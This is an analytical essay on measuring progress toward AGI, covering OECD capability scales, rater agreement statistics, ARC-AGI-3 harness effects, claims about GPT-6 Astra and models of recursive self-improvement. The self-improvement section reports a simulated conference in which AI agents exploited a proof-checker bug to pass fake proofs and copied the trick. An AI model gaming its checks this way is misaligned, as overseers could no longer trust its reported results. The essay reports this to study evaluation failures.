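These values suggest how the index works. On a five-level scale, the gap in one domain can't be more than 4, so the average gap across domains can't be more than 4 either. Six of the ten values in the table are higher than that, which means that the index probably adds up the gaps. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* also calls it a "total gap index". If *r* is the level that a job needs in a domain and *a* is AI's level, a simple formula that would fit is

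gap index = sum over the nine domains of max(0, *r* − *a*).

With the November 2024 ratings, a job that needed level 5 in everything would then score 23.

A formula like this subtracts one ordinal level from another and adds the results, so it treats all steps as equal. Suppose AI is at level 2 in three domains. Job X needs level 3 in all three, and job Y needs level 5 in one of them and no more than level 2 in the others. Both jobs have a gap of 3. If the levels were numbered 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 to reflect harder steps near the top, the gap would still be 3 for X but would be 7 for Y. Job X seems much closer to automation in practice, because an advance of one level in each domain would close its gap.

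The results at the bottom of the scale are safer. Billing clerks, file clerks and data entry keyers score at or near zero, according to Wealth Professional. If the index counts only shortfalls, a score of exactly zero means that AI meets the required level in every domain, whatever the size of the steps. This is the minimum rule applied to one job. If a surplus in one domain could cancel a shortfall in another, a job could score zero even though AI lacked an ability the job requires.

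The order in the middle and at the top is less reliable. Managers at 5.5, health professionals at 5.7, and teachers and lawyers at 5.8 could easily change places under a different numbering. Each group's figure is presumably also an average across many occupations, which is another step that requires equal intervals.

An obvious robustness check would be to renumber the levels in several ways and see which occupations change rank. The abstract doesn't mention such a check, and neither do the summaries by Digital Watch and Wealth Professional. A different test estimates the effect of raising AI's cognitive abilities by one level. According to Wealth Professional, exposure would then spread from clerical work to computing and mathematics, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. This test shows how sensitive the results are to progress in AI, but not whether they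 depend on treating the steps between levels as equal.

The OECD presents the index as a measure of potential exposure, not a forecast of job losses, which also depend on cost, regulation and what societies want. It adds that some occupations are exposed mainly to language and reasoning systems and others mainly to robots. Quite different inventions may therefore be needed to automate two jobs with the same total, so anyone planning retraining would need the nine separate gaps as well as the total.

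### The slowest domain sets the date

Under the minimum rule, human-level AI arrives when AI reaches human level in every domain, while under the median rule, five of nine domains are enough. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to reach level 5 in these years, which are invented for illustration.

| Domain | Level 5 |
|---|---|
| Language | 2028 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 2029 |
| Problem solving | 2030 |
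| Vision | 2031 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2032 |
| Creativity | 2033 |
| Social interaction | 2035 |
| Manipulation | 2041 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2044 |

The forecaster's single set of beliefs about AI then gives three dates for human-level AI: 2032 by the median rule, 2044 by the minimum rule, and 2035 by the minimum rule without the two physical domains.

The rules give different results even when no domain is slower than the others. If each of the nine domains has an 80% chance of reaching level 5 by 2040, and the domains are independent, there is a 13% chance that all nine do so and a 98% chance that at least five do. The domains aren't independent, however, since a better way to train AI would probably help in many of them at once. If they always rose together, both figures would be 80%. A forecaster who uses the minimum rule therefore needs to estimate how closely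 progress in the domains is linked, as well as a date for each.

Physical skills look most likely to come last. The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed generally expected slower progress there than in mathematics, programming or well-defined reasoning, though they thought fast progress was still plausible. The paper also extends past trends to estimate the length of task that AI will complete half the time by mid-2030. In the Progress Continues scenario, the estimate is 24 days for software engineering, 2 days for controlling a simulated robot arm and 1 day for driving without human help. In the Progress Accelerates scenario, the first two rise above a month, while driving stays at 1 day.

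If that is right, a better language model should hardly change a forecast of AGI under the minimum rule, unless it also improves robots. Cheaper robot parts might change the forecast more. Hobbs and colleagues expect them to allow more experiments and produce more of the data that robots lack.

The minimum rule also puts a lot of weight on single ratings. Suppose AI is actually at level 5 in all nine domains, but each rating independently has a 10% chance of being too low. Then there is a 61% chance that at least one rating will be too low and the panel will wrongly conclude that AI is below human level. The verdict may also depend on the domain with the weakest evidence, and the OECD had little evidence for the upper levels of manipulation.

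## How ratings are checked, and whether different scales agree

One wrong rating can overturn a verdict under the minimum rule, so it is important to detect errors. An engineer can check a new thermometer against a better one, but there is no better measure of an AI system's problem-solving level, so researchers have to rely on indirect checks.

Suppose a panel places an assistant at level 4 on the OECD's problem-solving scale after watching it solve 60 logic puzzles. The table lists five checks and a way this rating could fail each one.

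| Check | What it concerns | How the rating might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | whether the evidence samples the whole domain | at level 4 a system must notice problems in social situations, and the puzzles include none |
| Construct validity | whether success comes from the ability that the test is named after | the assistant remembers the answers from its training data |
| Inter-rater agreement | whether other experts, working separately, choose the same level | a second panel chooses level 2 |
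| Prediction | whether the rating forecasts performance on new tasks | the assistant fails most of the scheduling problems that a hospital gives it |
| Stability | whether small changes in wording or harness leave the result alone | its success rate halves when someone rewords the puzzles |

A *harness* is the software around a model during a test, which sets its tools, memory and number of attempts.

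A rating can pass some of these checks and fail others. Two panels that watch the assistant attempt the same 60 puzzles will probably choose the same level, whether or not it had already seen the answers. A prediction check is harder to pass by luck, because memorised answers don't help with new problems. But it takes more work, since someone has to rate the system first and then collect results on tasks the raters haven't seen. Zhou and colleagues did this for their 18 demand scales, with moderate success on unfamiliar benchmarks.

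### Weighted kappa

The usual statistic for agreement on ordinal ratings is *weighted kappa*. Suppose panels A and B separately rate the same 50 systems in one domain, and happen to use only levels 2, 3 and 4.

| | B: level 2 | B: level 3 | B: level 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: level 2** | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| **A: level 3** | 4 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| **A: level 4** | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total** | 15 | 20 | 15 | 50 |

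The panels agree on 32 systems, or 64%, but they would agree on some of them by chance. If each panel kept its totals and handed out the ratings at random, both would choose level 2 for 15 × 15/50 = 4.5 systems on average. By the same calculation, both would choose level 3 for 8 systems and level 4 for 4.5, which makes 17 in all. Plain *kappa* is the share of the remaining 33 systems on which the panels do better than chance:

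(32 − 17)/(50 − 17) = 0.45.

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Plain kappa counts a disagreement between levels 2 and 4 as no worse than one between levels 2 and 3. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the two ratings:

weighted kappa = 1 − (total penalty observed)/(total penalty expected by chance).

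| Distance between ratings | Systems observed | Systems expected by chance | Linear penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 4 |

With linear penalties, the observed total is 16 + 4 = 20 and the expected total is 24 + 18 = 42, so weighted kappa is 1 − 20/42 = 0.52. With squared penalties the totals are 24 and 60, and weighted kappa is 0.60.

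The same 50 pairs of ratings give a kappa of 0.45, 0.52 or 0.60, depending on the penalties for disagreement. The order of the levels justifies a larger penalty for a larger disagreement, but it doesn't determine how much larger. A squared penalty treats a two-step disagreement as four times as bad as a one-step disagreement, and that assumption needs a separate justification, such as the practical consequences of each mistake. A published kappa means little unless the researchers state which penalties they used.

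Kappa also depends on which systems the panels rate. All nine of the OECD's ratings are 2 or 3. Suppose two panels rate 50 systems that are nearly all at level 3. Both panels choose level 3 for 46 of them, and each puts a different two of the other four at level 2. They agree 92% of the time, but panels with these totals would agree slightly more often than that by chance, so kappa is −0.04. The panels never agreed that a system was at level 2, so there is no evidence that they can tell the two levels apart. A useful study of agreement would include plenty of old and weak systems along with the newest ones.

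Raters can also be language models, which are cheap enough to rate thousands of tasks. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models use the same rubric to rate how exposed identical work tasks are to AI. Agreement was as low as 57%, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 depending on the model. County-level estimates of AI's economic effects based on these ratings were negative and statistically significant with one model but positive and insignificant with another. The ratings concern jobs, not levels of capability, but the method is close to that of Zhou and colleagues. So although GPT-4o agreed well with people on Zhou's rubrics, its successor might not agree as well.

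Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. Thirty experts who have read the same papers and seen the same demonstrations may all rate a system too high, or all too low.

### The OECD's peer review

According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the beta indicators went through a structured peer review in late 2024. The 25 reviewers came from AI research, psychology and education. Some judged whether the whole framework was comprehensive, and the others each assessed the scales in their own field.

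The review was mainly a check of coverage and the level descriptors, and a sensible one, since the reviewers were not the authors. It wasn't a test of inter-rater agreement, which would have required the reviewers to rate the same systems without seeing the authors' ratings. The OECD's description of the review includes no figure for how often anyone agreed.

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* acknowledges that many researchers may disagree with its judgements about the AI of 2024, or with the way it distributed capabilities across the levels. One researcher may think that GPT-4o reasoned better than the OECD's experts judged, while another may accept their view of GPT-4o but think that such reasoning belongs at level 2. Giving several raters the same descriptors and the same evidence would help to separate these two kinds of disagreement.

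Publishing the spread of opinions would also help with borderline cases, such as the language models' rating of level 3 in language. If 16 of 30 experts had chosen level 3 and the other 14 had chosen level 2, the median would be 3, the same as if all 30 had chosen it. A reader who saw the split would be much less surprised if the next panel chose 2.

Researchers could also test whether the scales predict performance on new tasks. One group of experts could place a few hundred new language tasks at levels 1 to 5, using only the descriptors. Testers would then check whether systems rated 3 usually succeed at tasks up to level 3 and usually fail at tasks above it. Where suitable tasks don't exist, someone would have to write them first. The OECD planned a workshop in 2026 to identify levels that lack good tests and expected to start developing new tests in 2027.

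### One problem at several levels

The OECD scales place the problem of hallucination at different levels. On the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, AI overcomes it only at level 5. The language scale places critical thinking at level 5, but the metacognition scale already includes critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. The OECD attributes this to different views of how hard the problem is and says a future version may need to harmonise the scales.

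The two scales don't quite contradict each other, because an ordinal scale ranks only its own steps. Hallucination could be one of the last problems that AI solves in memory and one of the first in metacognition. The descriptors also differ. A system may notice that its recollection of a court case is doubtful without being able to recall the case correctly. But a system that reliably noticed its doubtful recollections could decline to state them as facts, and would then hardly hallucinate. Full competence at level 3 on the metacognition scale would therefore achieve most of what level 5 on the memory scale requires for hallucination.

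The OECD's scales conflict more sharply over the systems of 2024. The OECD rates the best language models at level 2 in metacognition, and its short descriptor for that level includes telling apart "what they know and what they do not". But its comments on knowledge, learning and memory list awareness of gaps in one's knowledge as a level 4 ability that no AI agent had shown. The experts thus seem to have credited AI with an ability on the first scale and denied it the same ability on the second. The "most aspects" rule might justify the level 2 rating, since a system can lack one aspect and still reach the level. Even so, this looks like poor agreement between raters, and readers can see it in the published text without any statistics.

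For forecasters, this means a single advance could move the ratings by quite different amounts. If a laboratory ended hallucination in 2027, a panel might raise metacognition from 2 to 3 but leave knowledge at 3, because a system could still lack other level 4 requirements, such as learning step by step from interaction with the world.

### Ratings from November 2024

Descriptors based on human abilities may stay usable for decades, but the ratings go out of date as fast as the systems they describe. The OECD planned to recruit a panel of experts during 2025, survey them every month from 2026, and publish a first update at the beginning of 2026. It based the panel on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, whose members vote separately on written statements. Such a panel would be useful here partly because separate votes would provide the data needed to study agreement among experts.

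Early in 2026, the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described the indicators as a beta version and listed keeping them up to date as one of two priorities for the year. In late June 2026, the OECD's project page presented the new exposure measure but no expert panel and no update to the ratings, which were by then more than a year and a half old.

The OECD's ratings leave out some of the most important later developments. The OECD postponed the stronger reasoning models to the next edition, along with the *agentic* systems of 2025, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Its rating of 2 for metacognition covers only the agents that existed at the time of the evaluation.

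Old ratings can mislead people who use them as a baseline. In the Progress Stalls scenario, the best AI of 2030 closely resembles that of 2025, and the median and lowest ratings are both 2, as they were in November 2024. If Hobbs and colleagues started from the November 2024 ratings, the scenario's "2025" leaves out most of that year's progress. A forecast of "one level higher by 2030" would then describe something that had already happened in any domain where AI had risen a level by the end of 2025.

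*The OECD AI exposure measure*, from May 2026, compares what occupations require with "current" AI capabilities. If it relies on the 2024 ratings, it probably understates how close AI had come by then to meeting the requirements of some occupations, especially those that mostly need language and reasoning.

### A grading of the definitions

Definitions of AGI also need checking, because raters can't agree on whether a system meets a definition that leaves the decisive points open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) grades several kinds of definition as low, partial or high on five criteria. The grades show how well each kind supports public *adjudication*, in which independent evaluators could settle whether a given system is AGI. A definition can get a low grade even if it describes intelligence well.

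| Criterion | What a definition needs for a high grade |
|---|---|
| Testability | a test or threshold whose result others could reproduce |
| Generality | a range of different domains, fixed in advance, or tasks for which the system had no preparation |
| Autonomy | a clear statement of whether a system must act on its own |
| Comparison | a precise standard, such as a stated group of people |
| Stability | changes that are on record, apply only to later results and leave earlier results interpretable |

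Under the criterion for autonomy, a definition that explicitly includes a chatbot that waits for instructions gets the same high grade as one that explicitly excludes it, so the criterion doesn't favour autonomous systems.

| Kind of definition | Example graded | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at tasks | a composite of common claims | partial | low | low | low | low |
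| Able to replace workers | OpenAI's charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Position on a grid of levels | "Levels of AGI" | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Equal to an educated adult on mental tests | the ten-domain definition | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Efficient at learning new skills | Chollet's measure and the ARC-AGI puzzles | high | high | partial | high | partial |

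The position that no single definition of AGI is possible or desirable sets no threshold, so it gets a low grade for testability and no other grades.

The last two kinds of definition have the best grades, but no kind gets a high grade on everything. Aguilera Briones does not add up the grades because a total would hide the disagreements they are meant to show. This also avoids arithmetic on ordinal levels.

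He then applies the definitions to a common claim from 2023 to 2025, that existing systems were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim holds under the first kind of definition if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. "Levels of AGI" had rated such systems only Emerging. They failed the ten-domain definition because of their poor long-term memory. They were also bad at learning new skills, as the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition solved only 24% of the private puzzles. There wasn't enough evidence about how much work the systems could take over to judge them by the charter's definition. Two people could both use "a well-educated adult" as the standard and still disagree about whether a system met it, if one meant matching the adult on many tasks and the other meant matching the adult's whole profile of abilities.

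This last point is convincing, but the grades are less so. The definition with the worst grades is a composite that Aguilera Briones assembled himself, and he acknowledges that nobody proposed it in that form. A real proposal of the same kind might specify its tasks and receive better grades.

Aguilera Briones's own rules leave room for other grades. They make testability only partial if a decisive boundary or the way of combining results remains open. He gives the ten-domain definition a high grade for testability, but lowers its grade for stability because people can still choose how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and combine the results. A second grader could reasonably lower the testability grade for the same reasons. "Levels of AGI" gets a high grade for generality because it makes breadth part of the definition, but it leaves others to choose the tasks and decide what "most"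 means, which seems closer to his rule for a partial grade. He did all the grading himself, and he states that nobody has yet tested whether other graders would agree.

He also accepts that a high grade for testability doesn't establish construct validity for machines. A century of work on human tests shows only that different examiners can get the same result.

As Aguilera Briones notes, forecasting is a somewhat different purpose from adjudication, and it might lead to different priorities. A forecaster mainly needs to know that the test will still exist in ten years and that its result will mean the same thing. A vague position on autonomy matters less if the test defines what counts as a success.

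He doesn't grade the OECD indicators. By his rules, they would probably get a high grade for generality, because the nine domains are fixed in advance, and a partial grade for comparison, because some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. They would get at most a partial grade for testability as long as they keep both the "most aspects" and "all aspects" rules.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

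The evidence on learning new skills has changed a great deal since 2025. ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 successor to the coloured grid puzzles, is interactive. A system enters an unfamiliar environment without instructions in words and has to explore, infer the goal, work out how the environment behaves and plan its actions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, wants it to measure progress towards systems that acquire new skills efficiently.

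ARC Prize independently tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) summarises the results. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which isn't designed around any one company's models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests.

Changing the software around the same model thus added 37 points. That makes the score very unstable as a measure of the model alone. The instability is less troubling if the score describes the model together with its harness, since most people use a model inside a product that manages its memory.

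The standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, because it tests them all under the same conditions. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people. A person exploring a strange environment remembers why they took the last step, and would do much worse if they had to reconstruct their reasoning after every move. The higher score also fits the usual meaning of capability, as opposed to performance in ordinary use. A forecast that "an AI system will pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" would need to name the harness, because it would have been right with one and, on September's results, still unfulfilled with the other.

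The AGI Society also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person in ARC Prize's baseline on 96% of the levels. This is more relevant to learning efficiency than the percentage solved, because it shows how much practice the system needed in the environment. But it does not account for prior knowledge and earlier experience, as Chollet's measure does, and Astra had a vast amount of both from its training. By that measure, a person with far less experience who needed a few more actions could be the more efficient learner.

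ARC Prize warned against taking near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI. The test's narrow coverage surely justifies that warning, since a test without verbal instructions can't measure how well a system argues, explains or comforts someone.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra's release the start of "the AGI era". He suggested that people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, potentially with Astra, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, then said that AGI "has arrived". The AGI Society points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

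The AGI Society therefore compared Astra against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed. The list includes Turing's imitation game, the Wozniak coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and the Nilsson employment test, in which a system has to do ordinary human jobs. It also includes "Levels of AGI", METR's task lengths, video games, robotics and self-driving cars. The society had to cite evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a system must create something that its designers can't explain by its design. On 10 September, the society noted that several other proposed aspects of general intelligence had not been directly evaluated on Astra, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

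OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Percentages from different tests can't establish that Astra has a jagged profile, even when they vary this much. Its 41.4% on AutomationBench would be above human level if experienced office workers scored 35%, but far below it if they scored 90%.

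Some of the excitement in September was also about a different system. Within days of these statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. It said a more capable internal model had produced the proof and Astra had helped formalise and verify it. The AGI Society treats the proof as relevant to what OpenAI can build, but not as something Astra did by itself. The OECD's creativity rating, which depends on AlphaZero, raised the same issue.

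The main scales give little direct help with the dispute, because most of their published ratings belong to older systems.

| Scale or test | Published rating | System rated | What rating Astra involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | GPT-6 Astra | already done |
| "Levels of AGI" | Emerging AGI | chatbots of 2023 | agreeing on the tasks and on the meaning of "most" |
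| Ten-domain definition | 57 out of 100 | GPT-5 | testing all ten domains, including memory between sessions |
| OECD indicators | 2 or 3 in every domain | the best systems of November 2024 | a panel's judgement in nine domains, two of which need a robot |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | none in the original paper | three invented systems | giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults |
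| OpenAI's five stages | stage 2, according to Altman | o1 | deciding what counts as aiding invention |

METR's time horizon and Epoch's index are missing from the table because neither has a level that counts as AGI.

An excellent result on one scale may barely change a system's rating on another. ARC-AGI-3 is most relevant to on-the-spot reasoning, one of the ten domains in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points in that domain, so even if Astra's results justified full marks there, they would raise GPT-5's total of 57 only to 60. Someone who cares mainly about learning new skills could therefore see a breakthrough where someone using the ten-domain definition sees a small step. Astra may well have improved in other domains too, but other tests would be needed to show that.

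Scales can also rank systems in the same order but place them at different levels. Suppose one panel always rates a system exactly one level lower than another panel does, such as level 4 instead of level 5. Their ratings have a correlation of 1, yet the panels never agree on a level. Similarly, people with different definitions of AGI might all rank GPT-5 above GPT-4 and Astra above GPT-5, while one dates AGI to 2023 and another is still waiting for it.

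Three researchers whom Musser interviewed judge AI by different standards. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, uses breadth. He thinks AGI came with the first large language models because mastering language opens the way to an unlimited range of tasks, and he treats how well a system does them as a separate question. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, uses efficiency of learning. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from much less reading, so it shouldn't need to take in the whole internet. Ben Goertzel uses originality. He has used Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. Another benchmark score for Astra could change Goertzel's or Bach's mind only if the test measured what he cares about.

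Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, answered Huang with a more specific standard. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. This majority rule has an unusually high threshold, and they usefully set it before anyone had a result to defend, but a system could still pass while failing two tasks completely.

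The people who announce AGI also have something at stake. Brockman helps run the company that built Astra, and Huang's company sells the chips that such models run on. Aguilera Briones recommends recording such interests, along with who certifies a result and who may change the rules, without treating them as evidence that a claim is false. He traces how OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract, which had apparently let OpenAI decide when it had reached AGI. In October 2025, the two companies added an independent expert panel to verify any AGI declaration. In April 2026, they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. By the time Brockman said AGI was here, the declaration mattered much less to the contract than it would have a year earlier.

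## Whether human-level competence brings self-improvement

A declaration of AGI would matter much more if it meant that AI was about to start improving itself. Whether human-level AI brings recursive self-improvement with it is disputed, and there are at least four positions:

- Competence in every domain includes competence at AI research, so human-level AI can improve itself.
- Self-improvement needs only coding and research skill, so it can start while AI is still below human level elsewhere.
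- Neither kind of competence is enough, because experiments, computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas limit the loop.
- Self-improvement should be one of the levels on the scale.

### Good's argument

The case for expecting general competence to bring self-improvement goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits him with the idea later called the singularity. His argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) has five steps.

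1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

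Gizmodo, which quotes the passage at length, calls it a "simple and elegant proof". That is fair up to step 3, since a machine that beats everyone at everything intellectual also beats everyone at designing machines. But step 4 doesn't follow, because improvements can continue forever while the total gain stays small. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some measure and designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, with each gain half the previous one. The scores would keep rising but never reach 120.

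Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, starts from the same passage but treats the explosion as a question of how fast intelligence grows when a system uses it to produce more intelligence. He calls this use "cognitive reinvestment".

Good's argument also assumes a machine much more capable than a human-level one. Whether a human-level system can do AI research depends on which humans it is compared with and how many tasks it must match them on.

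| Standard | Does it include AI research? |
|---|---|
| Median adult in every domain | no, because few adults can do AI research |
| Median skilled adult on most tasks | only if AI research is among the tasks that the system passes |
| Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | yes, because AI research is such an occupation |
| Far better than anyone at every intellectual activity | yes |

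*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Such a system could be a competent translator, accountant and tutor without being able to train a better model, so AGI by this definition doesn't necessarily bring self-improvement.

One copy of a system that matches good AI researchers would add little to a laboratory of 1,000 researchers. But software can be copied, along with everything it has learned, so the laboratory could soon have the equivalent of 100,000. The DeepMind team therefore thinks AGI could eventually speed up AI research considerably, even if it were no better at research than people are.

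### Improvement before human level

An AI system can find a better way of training models without being able to dress a patient or calm an angry customer. Systems that are far from human level in most domains already contribute to AI development. Hobbs and colleagues note that some have produced better algorithms for running data centres, designing chips and training AI. Genewein and colleagues call such cases weak loops, because people still direct the process. They distinguish three ways a loop can work, each with a human counterpart.

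- *Genetic* improvement changes a system's code or the design of its hardware, much as evolution changed the human brain.
- *Memetic* improvement adds data, tools and written knowledge that later systems can use, as human culture does.
- *Cooperative* improvement comes from specialisation, which frees resources that the group can reinvest. Einstein could hardly have worked out general relativity if he had had to grow his own food.

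Memetic self-improvement doesn't require research skill. AlphaZero played against itself, searched ahead to find better moves than its first guesses, and trained on the results, so its next guesses were better. It reached superhuman play this way without anyone changing its basic design. But it improved only at board games, and it never learned to design a successor.

A loop that improves AI in general would have to do much more. AI researchers choose which experiments are worth running, notice when a result looks wrong and keep track of a project for months. On the OECD's scales, this work takes problem solving, creativity, metacognition and memory as well as language. The claim that AI needs "only" coding and research skill to improve itself therefore assumes a wider range of abilities than it suggests. A system with all these abilities would be below human level mainly in physical skills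 and in dealing with people.

It is also uncertain whether the loop would extend to those other domains. Training works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding. A system that writes training tasks for its successors could make them excellent at programming but no better at negotiating.

Automatic checking can go wrong even in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the proof checker counted the fake proofs as successes. Other agents copied the trick, while some protested, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A self-improvement loop that relied on such scores could train later systems to cheat. The DeepMind team calls this the "evaluation problem" and thinks it could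 stall self-improvement or make systems worse.

If the loop starts early, forecasters' dates for different domains depend on one another. Suppose someone expects human-level problem solving in 2030 and human-level robots in 2044, assuming research continues at its current pace. If AI triples that pace from 2030, the remaining 14 years of work take less than five, and human-level robots arrive around 2035. The actual speedup would probably be smaller, because robots also need physical trials, which AI can't speed up as easily.

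### A model of the loop

A simple model helps to separate loops that speed up from loops that fade. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Let *R* be research effort. The percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to

*R*^λ · *A*^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. With λ = 0.6, doubling their number makes progress about 52% faster instead of 100%, partly because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.4, the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve falls by about 24% each time software quality doubles.

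As long as people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ − β). The growth rate then rises only if λ is greater than β. The table shows how long each doubling of *A* takes if the first takes 12 months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
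| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| 3rd doubling | 9.1 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
| 6th doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 11th doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. This is *hyperbolic* growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. No real quantity becomes infinite, and Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions usually slow such growth long before then, bending the curve into an S shape.

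If the exponents are reversed, AI still does all the research and each generation still improves the next. Software becomes about 1,000 times better in 20 years, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Good's inference from better machines to an explosion therefore also requires λ to be greater than β, and no level of skill at AI research guarantees that.

### When part of the work stays slow

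In the model, researchers are the only input to research. But AI researchers would also need computing power for experiments, which would compete for the same chips the researchers run on. Suppose this shortage makes research effort rise only with the square root of *A*. Then λ is effectively halved. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the effective value of λ is 0.3, which is less than β, so the loop fades instead of speeding up.

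There is another limit if AI does only part of the work. Suppose a project takes ten weeks. Researchers spend eight weeks reading, coding and analysing results, and two weeks waiting for training runs, and they can't start any step until the previous one is complete. If AI does the eight weeks of work instantly, the project still takes two weeks. Automating 80% of the time therefore makes research at most five times faster. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the sequential work *k* times as fast, the whole project goes

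1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times as fast.

| Share of time automated | Speed-up if AI does it 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

A ceiling of five also eventually slows the loop with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. Suppose better software multiplies the pace of research by *A*^0.6 until the multiplier reaches five, when *A* is about 15 times its starting value. Software quality is then growing only about 1.7 times as fast as at the start, because ideas have become harder to find. After that, the multiplier stays at five while ideas keep getting harder to find, so each doubling of software quality takes about 32% longer than the previous one.

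An AI system that does all the coding but can't shorten the wait for experiments, or can't decide what to try next, gives research a large one-off speed-up rather than continuing acceleration. This is a serious problem for the view that coding skill alone can start an intelligence explosion. The speed-up could still matter enormously, since at five times the pace, five years of research would fit into one.

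The maximum speed-up can also change. An AI system that chose its experiments better might need half as many, which would cut the wait in the example from two weeks to one and raise the maximum to ten. But experiments may also get larger as the field advances. If the wait doubled to four weeks, the maximum would fall to 2.5. Genewein and colleagues expect physical work to be the hardest to accelerate, because nobody can speed up chemical reactions or chip manufacturing at will.

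They also raise the possibility that current AI can't form fundamentally new concepts, because it learns mainly from concepts that people already have. They doubt that a modern model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity. That may be right, but people also needed centuries of observation, so a fairer test would let the system run experiments. If new concepts did require physical experiments, the pace of those experiments would limit how fast AI could improve itself.

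### Estimating λ and β

There has never been a full self-improvement loop, so researchers can't fit the model to one. The ratio of λ to β can still be estimated from periods when progress was steady and research effort was growing. In the model, the growth rate stays constant only if extra effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty, which means that

λ/β = (doublings of *A*)/(doublings of *R*).

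Computer chips are one such case. *From AGI to ASI* cites a 2020 estimate by Bloom and colleagues that maintaining Moore's law, the trend for chips to double in power about every two years, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. An 18-fold rise is 4.2 doublings of research effort. Chips doubled 20 to 25 times over the same four or five decades, or roughly 5 or 6 times for each doubling of research effort.

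The 18-fold rise is often cited, correctly, as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. But the ratio is still far above 1, so progress would have sped up if better chips had brought a proportional increase in the number of chip researchers. The growing difficulty of finding ideas is therefore not enough to show that a self-improvement loop will fade. However, the estimate ignores factories and investment, and AI software may be quite different from chips.

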